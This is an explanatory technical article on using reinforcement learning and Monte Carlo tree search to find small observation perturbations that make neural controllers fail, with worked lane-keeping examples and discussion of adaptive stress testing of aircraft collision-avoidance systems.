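# Finding the small input disturbances that make a neural controller fail, using reinforcement learning

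## Why small observation errors can add up to a failure

A neural controller is a neural network that converts what a machine observes, such as a camera image, a position reading or a set of joint angles, into a command, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. Engineers train the network on recordings of skilled operation or by trial and error in a simulator, and after training the network stays fixed. Unlike in photograph labelling, each output changes the next input, which matters for safety. A steering command moves the car, the camera then records the road from a slightly different place, and the network uses that new image to compute its next command. Engineers call this cycle the closed loop.

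A controller that does well in ordinary tests may still fail when its observations are slightly wrong for many steps in a row. Testers look for such cases with a second program, the adversary, which picks an error for each step and learns from simulated runs which errors lead to an accident. A failure sequence is a series of errors that leads to an accident, together with the states it produces.

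### A wrong reading does not move the car

An observation perturbation changes what a controller observes but not the true state of the world. It can still cause a failure because the controller bases its commands on what it observes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car that plans its route from GPS. The GPS reports the wrong position, so the car follows a route that would be safe from the reported position and hits a wall. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, describe a simulated spacecraft whose altitude reading is too high, so its controller fires the thrusters too late and it crashes.

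Unlike an observation perturbation, a gust of wind, a heavier load or a patch of ice changes the state itself or how it responds to commands, so even a controller with perfect readings would have to cope with it. Sometimes no controller could, as when an oncoming car swerves across at the last moment. An observation perturbation can only make the controller issue a command that it would have issued for some other observation, so a failure under a very small perturbation usually indicates a flaw in the controller. A failure under a large one reveals little about the controller, since any controller fails if its readings are wrong enough. Testers therefore limit the perturbation, usually by setting a maximum change, written δ, that the adversary may make to any single input value at one step.

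A small error in a neural network's input can cause a large error in its output. The best-known evidence is the adversarial example, an input altered by a small, deliberately chosen amount to make the network's output wrong, often without any change that a person would notice. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, show how to build one for a linear function, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Nudging every value by δ, up or down according to the sign of its weight, makes the small changes in output add up. Their game-playing networks take in four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 values. If the weights were of equal size, nudges chosen this way would shift the output 28,224 times as far as a single nudge does, while nudges in random directions would mostly cancel and typically shift it about 168 times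 as far. Deep networks are not linear, but they are often close to linear over surprisingly wide ranges of input, so the same method tends to work on them.

### One step and many steps

One safeguard is to check that no perturbation within δ changes the command by more than some small amount ε. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, call this property local robustness. Verification solvers can check it for a given image, either proving that it holds or returning an input that violates it. However, local robustness only limits the error in a single command, so it doesn't rule out a failure caused by small errors adding up over many steps.

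Let y be a car's distance from the middle of its lane, in metres, and d the error in its reading of that distance. At each step the controller steers the car back by a tenth of the distance that it reads:

y(t+1) = y(t) − 0.1 × (y(t) + d(t))

If the car starts in the middle and one reading is wrong by half a metre, the car moves 5 cm to the side, and less than 2 cm of that remains after ten correct readings. If the same error persists, the car is 33 cm off after ten steps and 48 cm off after thirty, and it settles at half a metre. A controller that corrects a twentieth of the measured offset at each step, instead of a tenth, responds half as much to every reading error, so it looks twice as robust in a one-step test. Under a persistent error it still ends up half a metre from the middle, only later. If the error instead falls to the left or the right at random, the car typically wanders about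 11 cm from the middle.

With this simple controller, the car's deviation never exceeds the error in the reading, but neural controllers don't guarantee this. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, ran three networks that steer a car from camera images through 90 simulated scenarios each. They tested each network both offline, by comparing its steering angles with the correct ones on a fixed series of images, and online, by letting it drive in the simulator. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below 1° on every image, but the small errors accumulated until the car was more than 1.5 m from the centre of the lane.

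The two tests disagreed in 45.5 to 63.3 per cent of the scenarios, depending on the network. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the offline test showed an acceptable average error and the online test showed an unsafe departure. In the other two, the road was too short for the drift to build up. The share of disagreements depends on the thresholds, which here were an average error of 2.5° and a departure of about one metre. These were the networks' own errors, without any added perturbation, and an adversary could have built on them.

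Accumulation is only part of the explanation. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 driving models and compared their prediction errors with how well they drove in simulation. They reasoned, in line with the calculation above, that errors that vary independently cause slight oscillation, while a lasting bias to one side ends in a crash. Among the better half of the models, the squared steering error had a correlation of only 0.39 in absolute value with the rate of completed trips. Summing the errors over successive steps, which ought to expose a bias, gave a correlation no better than the plain absolute error did. Adding images from two side-facing cameras raised the correlation to 0.77. Those images resemble what a car records once it has already strayed, and a controller that cannot recover from there will fail after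 its first mistake. Two of their models had similar prediction errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, typically after mistiming a turn or turning the wrong way. So a large error at a single step can also cause a crash if the car has no room to recover.

Later evidence is even less favourable to one-step measures. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison with 82 models on longer and busier routes. Two measures with correlations of about 0.65 in the earlier study had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with a score that also penalises collisions and other infractions.

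### Markov decision processes and reinforcement learning

The standard mathematical description of step-by-step control is the Markov decision process, and keeping a car in its lane is a simple example. The *state* is the information needed to predict what happens next: the car's position across the lane, its heading and its speed. The *action* is the steering command. The *transition* gives the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action. The *reward* is a number for each step, such as +1 while the car stays in its lane and −100 when it leaves. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run. For runs without a fixed end, the reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, with γ a little below 1, to keep the sum finite. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action.

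Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high return by trial and error. The learning program steers the simulated car, almost at random at first, records the rewards, and shifts its policy towards actions that preceded higher returns. It needs no formula for the transitions, because the simulator supplies the next state. Because it evaluates an action by the whole return, it can link a steering command to a good or bad result that arrives twenty steps later. An adversary needs this ability to find observation errors that have no visible effect at first.

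In these terms one can ask how far a one-step guarantee carries. Zhang and colleagues proved that the return a policy loses under the worst possible observation perturbations is at most

α × (largest change in the policy's action probabilities at any one state), where α = 2 × (1 + γ/(1−γ)²) × (largest reward in absolute size).

Total variation distance measures the change in action probabilities, from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for policies with no action in common. A guarantee for single steps therefore implies only a much weaker guarantee for whole runs. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, returns lie between −100 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 200. But α, which multiplies the distance in the bound, is about 19,800, so the bound is informative only if every perturbation shifts the action probabilities by less than about one percentage point. For a deterministic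 controller, a single perturbation that changes the action makes the bound useless.

An adversary that looks ahead can do more damage than one that pushes the controller as far off as possible at every step. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, construct a small grid world in which the best route and the most damaging route both pass through the same square and leave it to the right. An adversary that always changes the controller's action blocks the damaging route. To cause the worst outcome, it has to leave the observation at that square unchanged, and it can only learn this by looking ahead.

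### Why not simulate at random, or prove safety outright

In the lane example, suppose each reading is wrong by half a metre, with equal chances of left and right. Thirty errors in a row to the same side then occur about once in 540 million runs. Real failures can be rarer than that. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate for jet transport at roughly one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours, or one every eight or nine years at present traffic. Testers can skip the uneventful hours by starting each simulation with two aircraft already near each other, in a situation drawn from a statistical model of recorded radar tracks. Even then, as *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out, random sampling is not guided towards failures and has to hit on the right values in the right order. Methods that deliberately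 draw rare values more often find failures faster, but they don't use the problem's step-by-step structure.

Proof would be better than any search because it covers every case. For a closed loop, it has to cover every state the machine could reach, every observation it could receive there and every command that could result. According to Julian and colleagues, this works when the network has few inputs and there is an adequate mathematical model of its surroundings. A camera-driven controller in a photorealistic simulator meets neither condition, because the images have many pixels and nobody has a usable formula for how those pixels change as the machine moves. Practitioners then tend to simplify the model or verify one part of the system, and the proof holds only for what they verified. A search can run against the full simulator, but a failure may still exist even if the search finds none.

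### Two lines of work

The search methods come from two groups of researchers who started with different questions. The first group worked on aviation. In 2015 Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and three co-authors introduced adaptive stress testing (AST), which uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely path to a failure in a simulator. They developed it on ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration was then preparing ACAS X to replace the existing system, TCAS. Failure meant a near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes in encounters of two and three aircraft, searched separately for cases where ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, and reported the results to the developers.

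None of this work involved a neural controller, because ACAS X looks up its advice in a large precomputed table of numbers. The disturbances also didn't have to be observation errors, since AST can use any random influence in the simulator, including the behaviour of other traffic. Researchers soon applied the method to autonomous cars, and *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applied it to the software that predicts an aircraft's path.

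The second line of research began in 2017 with video games. Huang and colleagues took networks trained by three different algorithms to play four Atari games and used the networks' gradients to perturb each frame. They changed each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in many cases the score fell by half or more. In Pong, the perturbations made the network miss the ball. This shows how sensitive the networks were, but storing the frame as an ordinary 8-bit image would erase such a small change, so no 8-bit camera could have delivered it. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) independently reported similar weaknesses at the same time. Others later perturbed only a few well-chosen frames or steered the player towards a state of their choosing, and by 2020 Zhang and colleagues were attacking simulated robots as well as games. These researchers studied how far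 the return could fall within a given δ and cared little about how probable the perturbations were.

In 2020, Julian and colleagues used adaptive stress testing (AST) to search for likely sequences of image disturbances that would cause a failure in a neural network that uses a camera to steer a taxiing aircraft.

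## Setting up the search as a decision problem

To search for failure sequences with reinforcement learning, a tester defines a separate Markov decision process for the adversary. The adversary's state is the full simulator state, and its action at each step is a disturbance. Each transition is one pass through the closed loop, so the controller is part of the adversary's environment. The adversary receives the true state, while the controller receives only the altered observation. The adversary doesn't need access to the network's weights, because running the simulator forward is enough. The reward must specify the kind of failure the tester wants to find, and most of the difficulties arise in designing it.

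### A fixed controller leaves an ordinary decision problem

In 2020 Zhang and colleagues defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), which extends an ordinary Markov decision process with a set B(s) of observations that the adversary may present in each state s. B(s) usually contains every observation within δ of the true values. At each step the adversary picks an observation ŝ from B(s), the controller draws its action from its policy π(a | ŝ), and the environment transitions from the true state s.

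They proved that if π stays fixed, the best adversary in an SA-MDP is the optimal policy of an ordinary Markov decision process. The proof constructs that process. Its states are the same as before, its actions are the observations ŝ, and its transition probabilities average over the commands that the controller might issue:

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) × p(s′ | s, a)

The right-hand side contains only the current state and the observation the adversary presents, which is its action. The next state therefore depends only on the adversary's current state and action, as a Markov decision process requires. The adversary's reward is the negative of the controller's expected reward.

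The construction lets the adversary choose any observation but gives it a large negative reward, C, for choosing one outside B(s). The required size of C follows from the proof. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, an adversary that always stays within B(s) has a discounted return of at least −100. One that leaves B(s) once can collect at most 99 afterwards, so any C below −199 is enough. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) avoids the penalty in practice by having the adversary output a change to the observation and clipping the result to B(s).

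The lemma makes everything known about ordinary Markov decision processes available to the tester. Under mild conditions such a process has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, so the worst adversary needs neither randomness nor memory. The controller's expected return under that adversary, V(s), satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

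A program can start from any guess for V and repeatedly apply the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less, so the values converge to the true worst case. According to *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an attacker who knows the environment and the policy can compute the optimal attack in polynomial time, and one who knows neither can learn it from a polynomial number of samples.

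Such guarantees are of little use for a camera, because the number of possible observations is enormous. The taxiing network of Julian and colleagues reads images of only 8 by 16 pixels. Even if the adversary could only raise or lower each pixel by δ, it would have 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, perturbations to choose from at every step. The lemma guarantees that a worst adversary exists and that reinforcement learning is a suitable tool for finding it, but not that a particular search will succeed.

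The controller also has to be stationary, meaning that it always responds to the same observation in the same way. A controller that is still learning breaks this condition. So does one with memory, such as a recurrent network or a filter that averages several frames, because its response also depends on earlier observations. The usual remedy for memory is to include it in the state. Lee and colleagues, for example, define the simulator's state as the internal state of the system under test and the state of its surroundings. This makes the adversary's problem Markov again, if the simulator gives access to that internal state.

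Designing a controller to withstand the worst adversary is much harder than finding that adversary. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues illustrated this with an example that has three states and two actions, in which the adversary can make any state look like any other. The policy that is best without an adversary has a return of 100 from every state, but the adversary reduces it to 0. A policy that chooses at random has a return of 50 with or without the adversary, because it ignores what it observes. Another policy has a return of 100 from two of the states even under attack, but 0 from the third. No policy is best from all three states, so the designer has to decide which states matter most. Testers don't have to make this choice because they leave the controller unchanged.

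### A policy that fails without any network error

The lemma holds for any fixed policy, whether or not a neural network computes it. Zhang and colleagues used this in 2021 to show that a controller can be vulnerable even without a neural network. Their example is a gridworld, a board on which the player moves from square to square. Reaching the target gives a reward of +1 and ends the game, and each encounter with a trap gives −1. They computed the optimal policy exactly and stored it as a table with one action per square. The adversary could replace the player's true position with the square directly above, below, left or right of it.

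The player reaches the target without the adversary, but repeatedly runs into a trap under the optimal adversary. The player's reported reward of minus infinity must be the undiscounted sum, because with the paper's discount factor of 0.9 the discounted return cannot fall below −10.

Every action in that table is correct for its square, but the right move for one square can be disastrous on the next. A controller with memory can check whether the reported position fits the moves it has just made, which a table can't do. A solver for partially observable problems, in which the player has to infer its state from a history of observations, produced a controller with eight internal states. This controller earned a nearly perfect reward against the same adversary. However, that adversary was optimal against the old table, so the result doesn't show how the new controller would do against an adversary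 trained on it.

A failure sequence can therefore occur because the network reacts too strongly to small changes in its input, or because the policy leaves no margin for a wrong reading. Training the network to respond more smoothly addresses the first cause, but it may not help a policy that steers close to a trap because that route is the shortest.

### Three objectives

Stanford AI Lab's introduction to black-box safety validation distinguishes three goals for an adversary: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the overall probability of failure. Work on observation perturbations mostly uses the second goal or one of two objectives based on a bound.

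For the most likely failure, the tester needs a disturbance model p(w | s), which gives the probability, or for continuous values the probability density, of each disturbance w in state s. The adversary then solves

maximise p(w₀ | s₀) × p(w₁ | s₁) × … × p(w_T−1 | s_T−1), subject to s_T being a failure state.

Multiplying the terms assumes that the disturbances are independent from one step to the next. Real sensor errors often persist. For example, a camera that has slipped in its mount is off by the same angle in every frame. An independent model makes such a run look far less likely than it is. The tester can correct for this by including the previous error in the state, so the probability of the next error can depend on it.

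The lowest-reward objective uses no probabilities. The adversary minimises the controller's return while keeping every observation within the bound B(s), with no penalty for any disturbance that stays inside it. The search always has a lowest return to find, even if the controller can't fail within the bound. A low return also isn't necessarily a failure in the tester's sense. In the 2021 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, an earlier attack made two simulated robots stop moving, which left them with a small positive return. The learned adversary made them run away from the goal, which gave a negative return. Whether running away is worse than stopping for a real robot depends on what is physically behind the robot.

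The third objective, the smallest peak, is to find a failure sequence whose largest single disturbance is as small as possible. An engineer can compare the size of that disturbance with the sensor's data sheet. Julian and colleagues came close to measuring it by repeating their search with different bounds. With pixel values between 0 and 1, they found no failure when the perturbation was 0.027 and found one after 26 steps when it was 0.028. A search can miss failures, so certifying 0.027 as safe would take a proof that no disturbance up to that size causes one.

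### The objectives in a three-step example

Take again the lane-keeping controller that corrects a tenth of the offset it reads. Let x be the car's offset and w the displacement caused by the observation error:

x(t+1) = 0.9 × x(t) + w(t), with x(0) = 0

Suppose that each w follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), independently of the others, and that the run is a failure if x(3) ≥ 3. The unit of distance is thus one standard deviation of w. After three steps,

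x(3) = 0.81 × w(0) + 0.9 × w(1) + w(2)

An early displacement has less effect because the controller has had time to correct part of it.

The logarithm of the N(0,1) density is −w²/2 minus a constant. The constant is the same for every three-step run and is left out here, so the most likely failure is the sequence that reaches 3 with the smallest sum of squares. At the optimum, each displacement is proportional to its weight in x(3). Otherwise the adversary could reach the same offset with a smaller sum of squares by shifting some of the displacement to another step. The squared weights add up to 0.6561 + 0.81 + 1 = 2.4661, and multiplying each weight by 3/2.4661 gives displacements of 0.99, 1.09 and 1.22. The log-probability is −9/(2 × 2.4661), or −1.825. A single displacement of 3 at the last step would also cause a failure, but its log-probability is −4.5, which makes it about 14.5 times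 less likely.

For the lowest-reward objective, suppose the controller's reward is minus the car's final offset and no displacement can exceed 1. The adversary's best choice is 1 at every step, which moves the car to 0.81 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.71. Failure requires an offset of 3, so it is impossible within this bound. For the objective of causing a failure with the smallest peak displacement, equal displacements are again best, and each must be 3/2.71 = 1.107.

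| Objective | Displacements | Largest | x(3) | Log-probability, without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely failure | 0.99, 1.09, 1.22 | 1.22 | 3 | −1.825 |
| Lowest reward with displacements up to 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2.71 | −1.5 |
| Smallest peak | 1.107, 1.107, 1.107 | 1.107 | 3 | −1.838 |

The smallest peak disturbance that causes a failure is the lowest bound at which the lowest-reward adversary makes the controller fail, so a tester can find it by raising or lowering the bound and solving the lowest-reward problem each time.

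The most likely failure and the smallest-peak failure are almost equally probable here, because the three displacements have similar weights. If the controller instead corrects half of the offset at each step, and w has the same distribution, early displacements have less effect on the final offset. The most likely failure then has displacements of 0.57, 1.14 and 2.29, while the smallest-peak failure has 1.71 at every step. The most likely sequence is now 2.7 times as probable as the smallest-peak sequence, and its largest displacement is a third bigger. The smallest peak helps an engineer decide how good a sensor must be, while the most likely sequence shows how an accident would probably unfold.

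None of these numbers is the probability of failure. In the original example, x(3) has a normal distribution with variance 2.4661, so it reaches 3 in about 2.8 per cent of runs. The most likely failure sequence is only one of the sequences that make up this 2.8 per cent. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* recommends finding it partly because no other failure can be more likely, which bounds the likelihood of failures. This bound applies to each sequence individually and not to their total probability, so a controller with very many unlikely ways to fail may be more dangerous than one with a single likelier way.

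### The reward in adaptive stress testing

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards. The most-likely-failure objective is a product with a constraint attached, so it needs translating. Lee and colleagues use this reward:

- log p(w | s) at every step before the run ends;
- a bonus R_E, zero or more, if the run ends in a failure;
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing.

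Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the failing run with the highest total is the most likely one. The bonus and the miss distance enforce the constraint and guide the search. In the aircraft encounters, the miss distance d was the distance between the two aircraft at their closest point. If the tester has no useful miss distance, a large constant penalty can replace it, but then every safe run gets the same penalty and the adversary gets no signal that it is getting closer to a failure. Once a run fails, the reward does not depend on how badly it fails. In the three-step example, ending at 5 earns the same bonus as ending at 3.

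The discount factor must be 1. With a smaller value, late disturbances would be penalized less than early ones, and the total would no longer be the log-probability of the run. With γ = 0.9, the failure with the smallest total penalty in the three-step example would have disturbances of 0.87, 1.08 and 1.33. Discounting would shift the disturbances towards the end for no reason connected with the car.

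Comparing the likelihoods of runs of different lengths requires care, because the constant omitted above adds −0.919 per step and a run that ends early has fewer steps. In the taxiing experiments of Julian and colleagues, a failure after 26 steps with perturbations of 0.028 had a log-likelihood of −125.8. A failure after 11 steps with perturbations of 0.040 had a log-likelihood of −98.1, so it counted as more likely even though its perturbations were larger. Both figures are consistent with a standard deviation of 0.01 and perturbations measured in standard deviations. If the perturbations were measured in raw pixel values instead, the normal density would be a hundred times higher at every point, which would add 4.6 to the log-likelihood at each step. The totals would then be −6.1 for the longer failure and −47.5 for the shorter one, so the longer failure would count as more likely.

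The reversal is possible because a probability density, unlike a probability, depends on the unit of measurement. A tester can avoid it by scoring each disturbance relative to the most likely one at that step, so that an undisturbed step scores zero. The two failures then score −101.9 and −88, and the shorter one ranks higher in any unit.

Other substitutes for the log-probability can change which failure the search finds without anyone noticing. For an autonomous car at a pedestrian crossing, *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* penalises each disturbance by its Mahalanobis distance, which in one dimension is the number of standard deviations from the mean. The logarithm of a normal density contains the square of that distance. If the penalty is the unsquared distance, as the paper's formula is written, one large disturbance can incur a smaller total penalty than several moderate ones.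 In the three-step example, the adversary would report the failure with disturbances 0, 0 and 3, because its total distance is 3 and that of the most likely failure is 3.30. The reported failure would be 14.5 times less likely than the most likely one.

### When a near miss scores higher than a failure

The reward enforces the constraint only if the bonus and the miss-distance penalty are large enough. Lee and colleagues require the difference between R_E and −d to be "sufficiently large" but don't give a figure. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* reports that testers generally set R_E to 0, which leaves only the miss-distance penalty to enforce the constraint.

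In the three-step example, take R_E = 0 and d = 3 − x(3). The most likely failure scores −1.825. The cheapest way of reaching a smaller offset x has a log-probability of −x²/4.932, so a run that stops there scores

−x²/4.932 − (3 − x)

The total is highest at x = 2.47, with displacements of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The log-probability there is −1.233 and the penalty for missing by 0.53 is −0.534, which add up to −1.767. This near miss scores higher than the failure, so a perfect search would return it. A tester who trusted the result would conclude that the controller cannot fail, when it fails in one run out of 36.

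To state the condition that prevents this, let L be the total log-probability of a run. A failing run scores L + R_E and a safe run scores L − d. The best failure comes out on top if, for every safe run,

R_E + d > L(safe run) − L(most likely failure)

In the example, the highest-scoring safe run beats the best failing run by 0.058, so any failure bonus above 0.058 makes a failing run score highest. Alternatively, the tester can leave the bonus at 0 and multiply the miss distance by a factor β. Near the failure threshold, moving the car one unit further lowers the log-probability by 1.2165, so β must be at least 1.2165 or the extra push will lower the adversary's score. The result therefore depends on the unit of length, and the same β may enforce the constraint when the miss distance is in centimetres but not when it is in metres.

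The aircraft work shows that the unit of distance can affect whether a safe run outscores a collision. Under Lee and colleagues' definition, two aircraft that avoid a near mid-air collision are always more than 100 feet apart, so every safe run has a miss distance above 100 in feet. One of the collisions they found had a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ under their model of air traffic, or a log-density of −39.8. With a bonus of 0, a safe run would need a log-density above 60 to outscore it. In metres, the smallest miss distance is about 30.5, and a safe run at that distance would outscore the collision with a log-density above −9.3.

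A tester can't check the exact condition in advance because it depends on the most likely failure, which the search is supposed to find. A cruder condition is easier to use: R_E should exceed the gap in log-probability between the undisturbed run and any failure already found. This is enough because no safe run is more probable than the likeliest run, which is normally the undisturbed one. In the example the gap is 1.825, so a bonus of 2 is enough. Before the search finds its first failure, the bonus acts as a limit on how improbable a failure may be. With R_E = 20 and no miss-distance term, the adversary gets a higher reward by leaving the controller alone than by causing a failure more than e²⁰, or about 485 million, times less likely than the undisturbed run.

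Over a long run, a failure can have a much lower log-likelihood than doing nothing. In one of their taxiing searches, Julian and colleagues let the adversary choose at each step between a perturbation of 0.035 in either direction and none. The failure it found lasted 35 steps and had a log-likelihood of −215.9. At 5 metres per second, an undisturbed aircraft reaches the end of the 200-metre test stretch in about 40 steps, with a log-likelihood of about −37. If the penalty for a safe ending had been less than 179, doing nothing would have scored higher than this failure. They set this penalty to α + β × distance, with both constants very large, so that the adversary would first find a failure and then make it more likely.

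When the adversary could choose only between two perturbations of the same fixed size in opposite directions, every step had the same penalty. The most likely failure was therefore the quickest one, and a safe run received a larger total penalty than a failure because it lasted longer.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* lists the values used in three applications. For a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart, where the disturbance is a force and not an observation error, the constants are α = 10,000 and β = 1,000. For the pedestrian crossing they are ten times as large in magnitude, and for the aircraft system the penalty is infinite. Such values are more than large enough to make failures score above non-failures, but they can hide small differences between failures when a neural network has to learn the scores. In the three-step example, the most likely failure and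 the smallest-peak failure differ by 0.013 in log-probability, and a network that predicts totals in the tens of thousands is unlikely to resolve a difference that small. A search with huge penalties may therefore find failures reliably but rank them poorly.

A multiplicative bonus for failure can do more harm than a small one. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* gives the whole reward at the end of the run, because each evaluation of the flight-planning software takes a lot of computation, and multiplies log p − d by 100 if the run ends in a failure. This raises the reward only when log p − d is positive. In the three-step example, log p − d is −1.825 for the best failure. Multiplying it by 100 would give −182.5, so the adversary would accept almost any other penalty to avoid causing a failure. The paper warns that its reward may not suit other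 problems.

### Simulators with hidden state

So far the adversary has been able to read the simulator's state and set the disturbance directly. Many simulators allow neither. For example, Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as a compiled program that did not expose its internal state. A simulator may also consist of many modules, each with its own memory, and the modules would have to be rewritten to collect all of their state at every step.

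Lee and colleagues work around this by letting the adversary choose random seeds. A seed is a number, or a short list of numbers, that sets the starting point of a program's pseudorandom number generator, so the same seed always produces the same "random" values. At each step, the adversary passes a seed to the simulator, which uses it to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model and then moves to the next state. The simulator returns the probability of that disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance. The controller and its surroundings can otherwise remain a black box.

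A seed determines the disturbance, so a list of seeds determines the whole run, and the adversary can use the list of seeds used so far as its state. It returns to an earlier situation by resetting the simulator and replaying the seeds that led there. Engineers can later reproduce a failure in the same way. This works only if all of the simulator's randomness comes from the generator that the adversary controls. For example, if the order in which two processes finish affects the result, a replay may not reach the same situation.

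Numerically close seeds don't produce similar disturbances, so the adversary cannot make a disturbance slightly larger by adjusting its seed, and it cannot follow a gradient. Drawing seeds at random produces each disturbance with the probability the disturbance model assigns it. The adversary's advantage over plain random simulation is that it can keep a promising beginning and try many continuations from it, as a tree search does.

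In the three-step example, an adversary that can only choose random seeds can still get close to the best sequence with a few dozen tries at each step, because about 16 per cent of seeds give a displacement above 1. For image inputs, independent random errors in thousands of raw pixels mostly cancel, so trying seeds would almost never produce a damaging pattern. Adversaries that perturb images therefore need to control the disturbance directly.

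Seeds also make it easy to compare two systems. To look for encounters in which ACAS X fails and the older TCAS does not, Lee and colleagues ran a simulator for each system and gave both the same seeds. The reward adds a bonus if ACAS X fails and subtracts it if TCAS does. It also subtracts ACAS X's miss distance, adds TCAS's, and includes the log-probabilities of both runs. As long as the two systems behave alike, they receive the same disturbances. Once they diverge, the same seed may produce different disturbances, because each is drawn for that system's current situation. An engineer who has retrained a neural controller could use the same method to look for cases where the new version fails and the old one did not.

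In the main test of ACAS X, the search covered 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs per encounter, and returned a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. The search always returns the run with the highest reward, even if that run contains no failure. The results for the other 82 encounters do not show whether the search missed a near mid-air collision or whether none was possible from those starting positions. If the bonus for a failure is too small, the search may also have found a failure but returned a run that narrowly avoided failure, because that run had a higher reward.

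## Solving the problem with tree search and deep reinforcement learning

Once the tester has defined the reward, a program has to find disturbances that score well. With ten possible disturbances at each of fifty steps, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences, far too many to simulate them all, so the program has to choose which ones to try. Monte Carlo tree search records the sequences it has tried from one starting state and extends the promising ones. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to pick disturbances in any state, including states it did not encounter in training.

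### Monte Carlo tree search, step by step

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree with the starting state at its root. Each branch is a disturbance, or the seed that produces it, and each node is the situation reached after the disturbances on the path from the root. The version that Lee and colleagues used on ACAS X runs one complete simulation per iteration.

The run starts at the root with selection. Among the seeds already tried at a node s, the program picks the seed a with the highest value of

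Q(s, a) + c × √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average return of the runs that used seed a at node s, N(s) counts the visits to the node, and N(s, a) counts the visits that used the seed. The square-root term is a bonus for seeds with few tries. Lee and colleagues set c to 100. At a node with 100 visits, a seed tried 25 times has a bonus of 43, and one tried 4 times has a bonus of 107. The seed with fewer tries gets the next run unless its average return is more than 64 lower. If the return is mostly miss distance, that difference is 64 feet or 64 metres, depending on the tester's unit, so c has to suit the scale of the reward.

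There are so many random seeds that, with selection alone, the program could try a new one on every visit and never return to any, which would amount to random sampling. Progressive widening prevents this by adding a seed only while the number already tried is below k × N(s)^α. With Lee and colleagues' values of k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, the first seven selections at a node go as follows.

| Visit N | 0.5 × N^0.85 | Seeds already tried | Result |
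|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | add a seed |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1 | reuse |
| 3 | 1.27 | 1 | add a seed |
| 4 | 1.62 | 2 | reuse |
| 5 | 1.96 | 2 | reuse |
| 6 | 2.29 | 2 | add a seed |
| 7 | 2.61 | 3 | reuse |

After 2,000 runs the root has about 320 seeds, with an average of six runs each. If the program spread its runs evenly, it would try only about two continuations of each first disturbance, and the tree would reach only three or four steps into a run that can last fifty. In practice selection favours some branches, which grow deeper. A smaller k or α gives a narrower, deeper tree.

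When the run reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, the program adds a node for it (expansion) and finishes the run with random seeds (rollout). It then works back along the path, updating the average return at each node (backup). If four runs through a branch averaged a return of −3 and the fifth returns −2, the new average is −2.8.

Averaging returns suits games, where an opponent's move or a dice roll may spoil a plan. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists it as one of the three techniques that make up MCTS. But a tester wants the single best run. Suppose ten runs begin with seed A and ten with seed B. Nine of the A runs return −3 and one causes a failure with a return of −1.9, while all the B runs return −2.5. B has the better average, so following the highest averages down the tree would miss the failure. The failure may not even be in the tree, because the program doesn't record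 the individual steps of a rollout. Lee and colleagues therefore store the best return so far and its complete list of seeds outside the tree, and update them after every run.

If the program cannot access the simulator's state, it returns to a node by replaying the seeds on the path from the root, so the simulator repeats the early steps in every run. The total computing time is roughly the number of runs multiplied by the time each run takes, including its reset. For each starting state, 2,000 runs of up to 50 steps require up to 100,000 simulator steps.

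The record-keeping in MCTS also takes time, so Lee and colleagues compared it with random simulation at equal computing time on a laptop. Across 100 aircraft encounters, MCTS found more near mid-air collisions the longer it ran, while random simulation found none at any time limit tested.

### Adversaries that learn a policy

MCTS has to search again from each new starting state, because its averages belong to particular sequences. Deep Q-learning instead stores what it learns in a neural network called a deep Q-network (DQN). The DQN estimates Q(s, w), the highest total reward that the adversary can still collect after applying disturbance w in state s. After each simulated step, training moves this estimate towards the reward just received plus the network's highest estimate for the next state.

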